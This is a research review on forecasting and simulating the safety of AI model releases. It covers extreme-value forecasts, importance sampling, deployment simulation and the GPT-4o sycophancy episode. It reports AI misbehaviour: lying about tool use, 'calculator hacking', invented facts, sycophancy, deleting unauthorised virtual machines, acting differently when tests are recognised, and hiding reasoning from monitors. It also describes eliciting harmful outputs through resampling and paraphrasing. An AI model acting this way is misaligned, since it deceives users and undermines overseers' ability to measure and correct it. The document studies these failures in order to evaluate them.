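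The very small worst-query error for power-seeking and similar choices is less impressive than it looks, because each question has only two answers, and where the model often picks the bad one, no forecast can be wrong by a large factor. On questions where no early prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the method's error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged answers over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended use.

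A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use because the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions. The average log error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst later query would be no worse than the worst early one would have given an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the highest probability started below 50% and later rose above it, the forecasts predicted the rise 75% of the time.

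The researchers also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget for finding dangerous queries, either on many queries from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. Accuracy rose to 79% when one option was more than 100 times as good as the other. A developer could therefore use the method to spot large differences in risk, but should not expand deployment on the basis of a forecast slightly below the limit.

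### When the line is wrong

The method assumes that early and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating all the queries about a substance from one instruction and dividing them at random. Real traffic is more varied. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 later queries will contain about ten. A line fitted to a sample with none would describe only the ordinary queries, however good the fit.

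Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tried eleven models from two families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The later group was only about eight times as large as the early one, so a developer can't avoid this problem just by making each step small.

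They divide the error into three parts. The first is noise, which tends to make the forecast too high when the developer uses ten points. The second is curvature. The straight line will be too low if the true relationship bends upwards as queries grow rarer, and too high if it bends downwards. The third is the missing kind of query, which always makes the forecast too low. This probably explains why Jones and colleagues mostly saw overestimates with their uniform queries while Schwarzer and Niekum saw underestimates with real ones. It also means the 34% rate of underestimates may not hold for a public release.

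The forecast also assumes that users don't change what they ask in response to the answers. Someone who gets a refusal may ask again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful queries to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the queries when they took its most likely answer to each, but with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers per query.

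Users may also reword a request, which takes no special skill. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each query, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading prejudice, Llama gave a harmful answer about 1 time in 8 million with the original wording and 28% of the time with the worst paraphrase. If users keep and share the wordings that work, later queries will be more dangerous than a random sample of early ones, and people who deliberately adapt to the safeguards will increase the difference.

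Finally, ten points are few for fitting a line. The ten highest scores among 1,000 queries cover the range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, so forecasting the worst of 100,000 extends the line beyond the data by twice the length of that range. If the top score in the earlier example had been −1.3 instead of −1.5, and the score at 100 queries had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have risen from 19% to 40%. With a top score of −1.7, it would have fallen to 5%. Even if the line were exactly right, the highest of 1,000 scores would often differ from its expected value by more than 0.2. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces the forecast's sensitivity to the top score but doesn't eliminate it.

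Forecasts become less accurate the further they extrapolate, and Jones and colleagues tested them for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they started with. A popular chatbot answers billions of queries a day, so forecasting from a sample of 1,000 would mean extrapolating to at least a million times as many queries. Jones and colleagues describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which seems too optimistic because the line could bend or a new kind of query could appear with each tenfold increase.

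Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split queries into a small early set and a large later set, forecast the worst later scores, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on an artificial task in which users try to extract a secret password, and also made the worst leaks far less likely. A gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of about 3 on the toxic WildChat prompts.

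This is promising, but Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the method needs deployment-sized sets of queries during training. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked thousands of longer replies for this and found no leaks from the trained models. A developer using the method would need to repeat such checks with measures not used in training.

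### Making rare failures common

To forecast the tail, the developer first needs each query's elicitation probability, which takes tens of thousands of answers to measure if it is around 1 in 10,000. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by sampling from an altered model that fails more often. The developer then gives each failure a weight,

weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model,

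and averages the weights over all the samples, counting zero for every harmless answer. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, with an average weight of 1/2,000. The estimate for the original model is then 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer had sampled the original model 500 times, it would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a failure.

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a vector to the original model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Their estimates also gave good forecasts for the worst of a new group of queries. But this was an easy test, because the new group was little more than twice the size of the old one, and a random split will usually put paraphrases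 of the same query in both.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model goes wrong in different ways from the original. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) use a related method in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend the original model with one that often fails, measure the failure rate at several blends, and extend the trend back to the original. They matched the accuracy of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. A commenter objected that the failure-prone model might insult people with "numbskull" while the original more often says "buffoon". Blending would then make "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the trend would underestimate how often the original insults people.

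Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, reverse the change until failures become common, and use the probabilities of the failing answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the safety training is restored. In one test, the model has to compare two secret codes without revealing anything through the time it takes. Two thousand runs typically produced no failure, while one batch of 1,024 runs with the altered model produced 124. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

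*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) covers the rarest events with reliable reference values. Its method changes a model's weights step by step to make an event more common, while limiting how far the altered model drifts from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling. But the events were things like the presence of particular words, and the models were the smallest GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma. It is uncertain how well the method would estimate the chance that a much larger agent deletes a company's database.

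Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model, repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. This avoids building a second model, but relies on recognising a dangerous answer from its beginning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods remain fragile for the rarest events and sometimes return an estimate of zero. A developer could easily mistake that failed estimate for evidence that the harm will not occur.

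Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators who can only send it queries cannot use them. The methods also estimate how often a model responds badly to given queries, but harm also depends on how often people send those queries and what they do with the answers. Developers can get the queries from a deployment stage or by replaying an earlier model's recorded traffic.

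The developer can also use each wider stage to check its last forecast. In the worked example, the line forecasts an elicitation probability of 6.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries. If the developer widens access to 10,000 queries and finds one at 25%, either the line is wrong or something has happened that would have less than a one-in-twenty chance if the line were right. The developer should then hold access where it is, find out what kind of query was responsible, and fit the line again. A result near 6.6% would support widening to 100,000 queries, but would provide little information about a kind of query that makes up one in a million.

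## Can the next stage be simulated before it begins?

A developer with a model already in use has a record of what people ask it. Before releasing a new model, it can run the same conversations through the new one and grade the replies, without exposing any users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, call this *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

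1. Sample recent conversations with the old model at random, and stop each one at a message from the user.
2. Remove the old model's reply to that message and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write a reply.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar faults, then estimate the *misbehaviour rate* for each known fault, meaning the share of conversations or tasks in which the model does a specified undesired thing.
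5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare them with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to add up some expenses, got an answer, and then asked it to check the total. The simulation gives GPT-5.4 both of the user's messages and GPT-5.2's first answer, and GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. Another model grades that reply using instructions that the team fixes in advance and reuses after release.

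Deployment simulation uses a random sample of ordinary conversations, unlike the hard tests described earlier, so its misbehaviour rate can serve directly as a forecast. But the forecast assumes that people will ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one.

### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They simulated GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates.

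They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

When a fault's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. The difficult prompts cover only some of the faults. On those, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

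The simulation did predict better, but that gap somewhat overstates its advantage. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any prompts, so the test predicted no change and the team counted this as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9 of 14, little better than chance. That is probably acceptable to a developer, since small changes seldom decide a release.

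Difficult prompts were less accurate than the simulation at forecasting the rates themselves. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent crime, so the team's formula predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. As with GPT-5's hard tests, prompts that had exposed failures in older models made a newer one look safer than it was.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast will correlate well, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others under every model. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a typical error of roughly 1.5-fold for both.

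### Where it failed

The simulation's best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 were far apart. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
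| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, falling to 17 cases per million replies. Instead, it became three times as common, at 352 cases per million, which was 21 times the forecast.

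The forecasts for five of the 20 faults were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, an error that could let a model pass a gate it should fail. If OpenAI had set a limit of 20 per 100,000 for encouraging emotional reliance, GPT-5.4 would have passed with a forecast of 10.6 and then far exceeded the limit. A developer could allow for such errors by requiring forecasts to be no more than a third of the limit, although that would not have been enough for calculator hacking.

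The simulation also failed its main statistical test, which was to forecast better than the assumption that nothing changes. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the real counts. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 faults but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time). The score gives most weight to common faults, and three of them largely decided the result. Most of the simulation's gains came from lying about tools and most of its losses from invented facts and calculator hacking, so a slightly different list of faults might have put it ahead. Its forecast was closer for 8 of the 11 faults that changed at least 1.5-fold, but a developer doesn't know in advance which faults those will be.

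The only forecasts the team made entirely before a release were inconclusive. It registered them on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and they did not clearly beat either rival forecast (p = 0.64 against the no-change forecast and 0.13 against the difficult-prompts forecast). The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. It later found two errors in the rival forecasts' figures, both of which had favoured the simulation. With these corrected, the simulation beat the difficult-prompts forecast at p = 0.047, though the team says this should not count as confirmation. The team deserves credit for publishing all of this.

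### Searching for new faults

Step 4 also includes a search for faults that nobody has thought to track. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search found it when they simulated that release in retrospect. OpenAI could therefore have known about the fault before users did. The simulation later got this fault's rate more wrong than any other's, so a simulation can reveal that a fault exists without accurately estimating how common it will be.

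After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. It concluded there was probably none more common than about 1 in 35,000. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the search never misses a fault that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is that people found one fairly common fault they already knew was there.

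### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people's conversations change between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after release. If the simulated rates differ from the real ones, the environment must be the cause, since the conversations came from GPT-5.4's own users. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on those conversations with its simulated rates on conversations from GPT-5.2's users. The model and environment are the same in both simulations, so any difference comes from the conversations.

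The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software but can't control what people will ask.

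However, repairing the simulation can make earlier forecasts harder to check. In its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 successor, OpenAI said it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. It therefore skipped the fifth step, which tests whether the method works. To make this check possible, it could have kept the old version running for one more release. The improved simulation of GPT-5.5 still differed from reality by a median factor of 1.5, though part of this was random noise.

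OpenAI now relies more on comparing simulations of the old and new models. This is sensible as long as both models react alike to whatever is unrealistic in the simulation, because the distortion then cancels out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison predicted about 30% fewer false claims to have completed work than its predecessor made.

The conversations caused smaller errors, but they also changed over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The latest GPT-5.2 conversations in the study dated from 31 January, almost six weeks before the first GPT-5.4 ones. The team thinks it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

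### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A developer that relied on such a test would underestimate how often the model misbehaves in deployment, and a larger test of the same kind would not correct the underestimate.

To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios meant to tempt a model into scheming. Many were recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

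Simulated conversations looked much like real ones, as one would expect, since everything except the last reply is real. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests.

But a model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works, so the team also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on such tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. On all three of the team's measures of test awareness, the result for the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the result for real traffic.

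Newer models may be better at recognising simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of coding work in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original records was 0.76%, but several models had produced those records, so the figures aren't directly comparable. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still misbehaved seriously about 57% less often than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it was being tested, but the check misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down.

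### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each can change files or contact other computers. The developer can't simply replay the task later, because the files have changed. The developer also can't test an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might delete the data that the test was meant to protect.

Williams and colleagues had a second model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes the response that the real system would probably have given. They gave it four aids:

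- the record of the original task, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it can run commands safely
- a database of real commands and responses from other tasks
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

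The judge couldn't tell the difference, but there may still have been one. The score has since fallen. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings passed as real 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol itself and 42.6% of the time for Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute separately tested Astra with simulated tools and found that the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

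Comparing the forecasts with what later happens is a better check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. In one case from real use, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it wiped three others instead. OpenAI says that its monitoring of staff use found increases similar in size to those in the simulation. This is good evidence for the method, but OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison, and some of the simulated tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of the model.

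To assess Astra, OpenAI ran 54,218 past tasks through both it and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the tasks came from OpenAI's engineers, and the company treats the result as evidence about use inside OpenAI more than about use by customers.

### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. To see what outsiders could do without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. People contributed these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of older OpenAI models.

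Forecasts from the public WildChat data were less accurate but still useful, with an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Besides lacking the private data, outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. When it was hidden from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults was 3.1-fold rather than 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

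*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the work to five OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the conversations predate that model by more than a year. WildChat was much worse for faults connected with tools and long tasks. They report errors about 37 times larger for those faults, but they must be using a different kind of average, because they put the mean error across all misalignment faults at only 3.6-fold. WildChat did worse on these faults because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

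The method appeals to outside evaluators mainly because they can put the same realistic questions to every company's models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates its own scenarios, the two methods gave almost identical rankings. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so it could share the same bias.

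An evaluator can't tell how accurate WildChat is for another company's models. OpenAI could measure the error only because it had the real rates, and WildChat may be unusually accurate for OpenAI's models because its contributors were using ChatGPT's predecessors. Other developers could resolve this by running the same comparison on their private data and publishing the errors.

### Simulated customers at a bank

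All these results on deployment simulation come from OpenAI's own staff. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method used by the digital bank Nubank, in which language models play the customers as well as the tools. Because a simulated customer reacts to what the agent says, the bank can test whole conversations instead of single replies, but no part of the conversation is real.

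In simulations of Nubank's card-delivery agent, only 22% of simulated customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 89% of real customers. When the bank's experts were shown both kinds of conversation, they correctly identified 70% of the simulated ones.

The simulation nevertheless picked out the best and worst of four versions of the agent, and its failure scores correlated at 0.74 with those from real conversations. That is weak evidence, because four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

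Nubank then used the simulation to choose changes worth testing on real customers. In one A/B test, an agent the bank had refined this way resolved 4.9 percentage points more cases without human help than the old agent did. In a later test, a replacement model the bank had first screened in simulation added another 8.8 points. These improvements were real, but they don't show how accurate the simulation was, because Nubank didn't run live tests of the versions the simulation rejected. Nubank uses simulation to filter changes before an A/B test, which is more modest and easier to justify than using it to forecast a rate.

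### What a simulation leaves out

OpenAI's method mostly tests one reply at a time. The conversation before that reply comes from the old model, so if the new model tends to flatter people a little more in every message, the simulation will show only one of those messages. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but those forecasts also graded only single replies. Neither approach would show harms that build up over months.

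The main study's sample also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats.

A grader often needs the model's chain of thought to tell a lie from a mistake, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating there. The monitor may therefore have missed some misbehaviour, which would explain part of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34. It probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning, but it could matter more for less visible faults such as concealed uncertainty.

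Simulation mostly can't measure the risk of rare catastrophes. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything less common than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion replies. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, and a developer could also use the extreme-value method described earlier. But both approaches need some dangerous conversations to start from.

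The developer may have no earlier conversations that test a new capability. If the old model couldn't make payments, nobody will have asked it to pay a bill, so its conversations won't show whether the new model pays the wrong person. The developer would have to invent payment requests, or give the payment tool to a small group of real users with a low spending limit.

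## What happens when an early stage measures the wrong outcome?

A deployment simulation mostly estimates how often a new model will show faults that somebody has already thought to count. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with a serious fault that the company wasn't counting. The update was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

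### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks an update went through at the time. Automated tests scored its mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests covered its answers on subjects such as suicide, but mainly checked whether a malicious user could get something harmful out of it. Experienced staff also talked with it at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they used it. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems.

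The automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that the company tested several candidates on users, and that the winner, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back every day.

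Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI overruled a correct diagnosis. In both accounts, it launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

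In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the software developer Willison (2025) considers overruling the testers the company's biggest mistake. It probably was, but that is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have disliked an update that turned out fine. If that happens often, overruling them might usually be reasonable.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

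### Why users' ratings favoured the fault

In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. If a new version flatters people more than the old one did, that fault may therefore raise its ratings.

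OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the update. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more of the high-scoring ones, and OpenAI had added these ratings to the score. It believes that this and other changes weakened the part of the score that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the update in the A/B test partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the test was a poor check on any errors those ratings had introduced.

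A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident. Suppose 52% of users prefer the new version's replies. With 1,000 users, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time, so a careful team might hesitate. With 10,000 users, that probability falls below 1 in 10,000. Adding users reduces random error, but it doesn't narrow the gap between what people prefer and what is good for them.

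A small test that measured sycophancy would have been more useful. Testers could have described the same foolish plan to both versions a few hundred times and counted how often each one praised it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### The heart drugs that passed their early test

Medicine has a well-known case of a misleading surrogate measure. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Patients who have the extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed sensible that drugs that suppressed them would save lives.

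The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began with a phase in which doctors looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), one of three drugs did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. Only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already succeeded in every randomised patient by the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats.

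Over an average follow-up of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Milder symptoms would not have warned the doctors either, because fainting, heart failure and other nonlethal problems were about as common in patients taking the drugs as in those taking a placebo. The doctors learned that the drugs were dangerous only by comparing the number of deaths in the two groups.

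### What a valid surrogate must do

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to be trustworthy. *Informed decision‐making* quotes his definition, which says in effect that a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it also has to capture everything that the treatment does to that outcome:

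risk of harm, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of harm, given the surrogate alone.

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the patient's eventual outcome. Similarly, two chatbot users who gave the same rating should be equally likely to come to harm later, whichever version they used.

People can easily mistake a correlation for this condition. In the made-up example below, with both versions of a chatbot, people who rate it highly do better than others.

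| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who rate it highly | 60% | 75% |
| Later harm among those users | 5% | 8% |
| Later harm among the rest | 10% | 13% |
| Later harm among all users | 7% | 9.25% |

A developer with data only on the old version would see that satisfied users come to harm half as often as dissatisfied ones. It would expect the new version's better ratings to bring total harm down from 7% to 6.25%, but harm rises to 9.25%. The ratings don't measure the new version's other effects on people. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the *surrogate paradox*. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* connects it with causes shared by the surrogate (here, the ratings) and the outcome. For instance, cheerful people might give higher ratings and also cope better six months later, for reasons unrelated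 to the chatbot.

Few measures could meet Prentice's condition in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as important in concept but of limited use in practice. Checking it also requires the long-term results that the surrogate was meant to replace. A developer could get those results from past updates, by following the users of several for six months each to see whether changes in ratings predicted changes in welfare. If they did, the developer would have some reason to trust the ratings for the next update, unless that update was of a new kind.

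### From faults found to health

Each stage of an AI release tends to rely on whatever its developer can measure in the time available.

| Measure | Where it usually comes from | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | Expert testing | Whether the testers looked for the right faults |
| Ratings | A/B test | Whether people like what is good for them |
| Retention (how many users return) | A/B test, opt-in preview | Whether people return because the system helps them |
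| Complaints | General release | Whether people who are worse off notice, and blame the system |
| Incident reports | General release | How many cases nobody reports |
| Health outcomes | Occasional research trials | Whether harm appears after the trial ends |

The health outcomes in the last row matter most, but whether a system passes a gate usually depends on measures in the rows above. HH did well on both ratings and retention. Flattery could easily raise both, so their agreement is weak evidence about welfare.

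OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but the MIT and OpenAI trial described earlier found that the heaviest users fared worst on average, though it couldn't show that heavy use was the cause. Use may also change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made that choice right after the conversation, so the effect may not have lasted.

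### Do good ratings predict how users fare?

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came perhaps the closest to properly testing the April 2025 decision. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. All three chatbots used the same model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and differed only in how they responded to people's views.

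Participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. By the end, those using the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. They were also nearly as willing to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one. A developer who relied on ratings to decide which version moved to the next stage would have picked the sycophantic one throughout.

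The harm was small, though. The sycophantic chatbot made no difference to how much time people spent with others, and it affected their emotional well-being no differently than the other two chatbots did. The researchers had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main one, and had chosen topics on which uncritical support was likely to be harmful. The trial is good evidence that ratings can be misleading, but weaker evidence that sycophancy seriously harms most people.

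It also suggests that a developer could feasibly measure welfare directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 400 people in each of two groups for three weeks. That is a tiny stage for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Detecting a slight worsening in ordinary users' lives takes far fewer people than detecting the rare harms discussed earlier, provided the developer asks users how they are doing.

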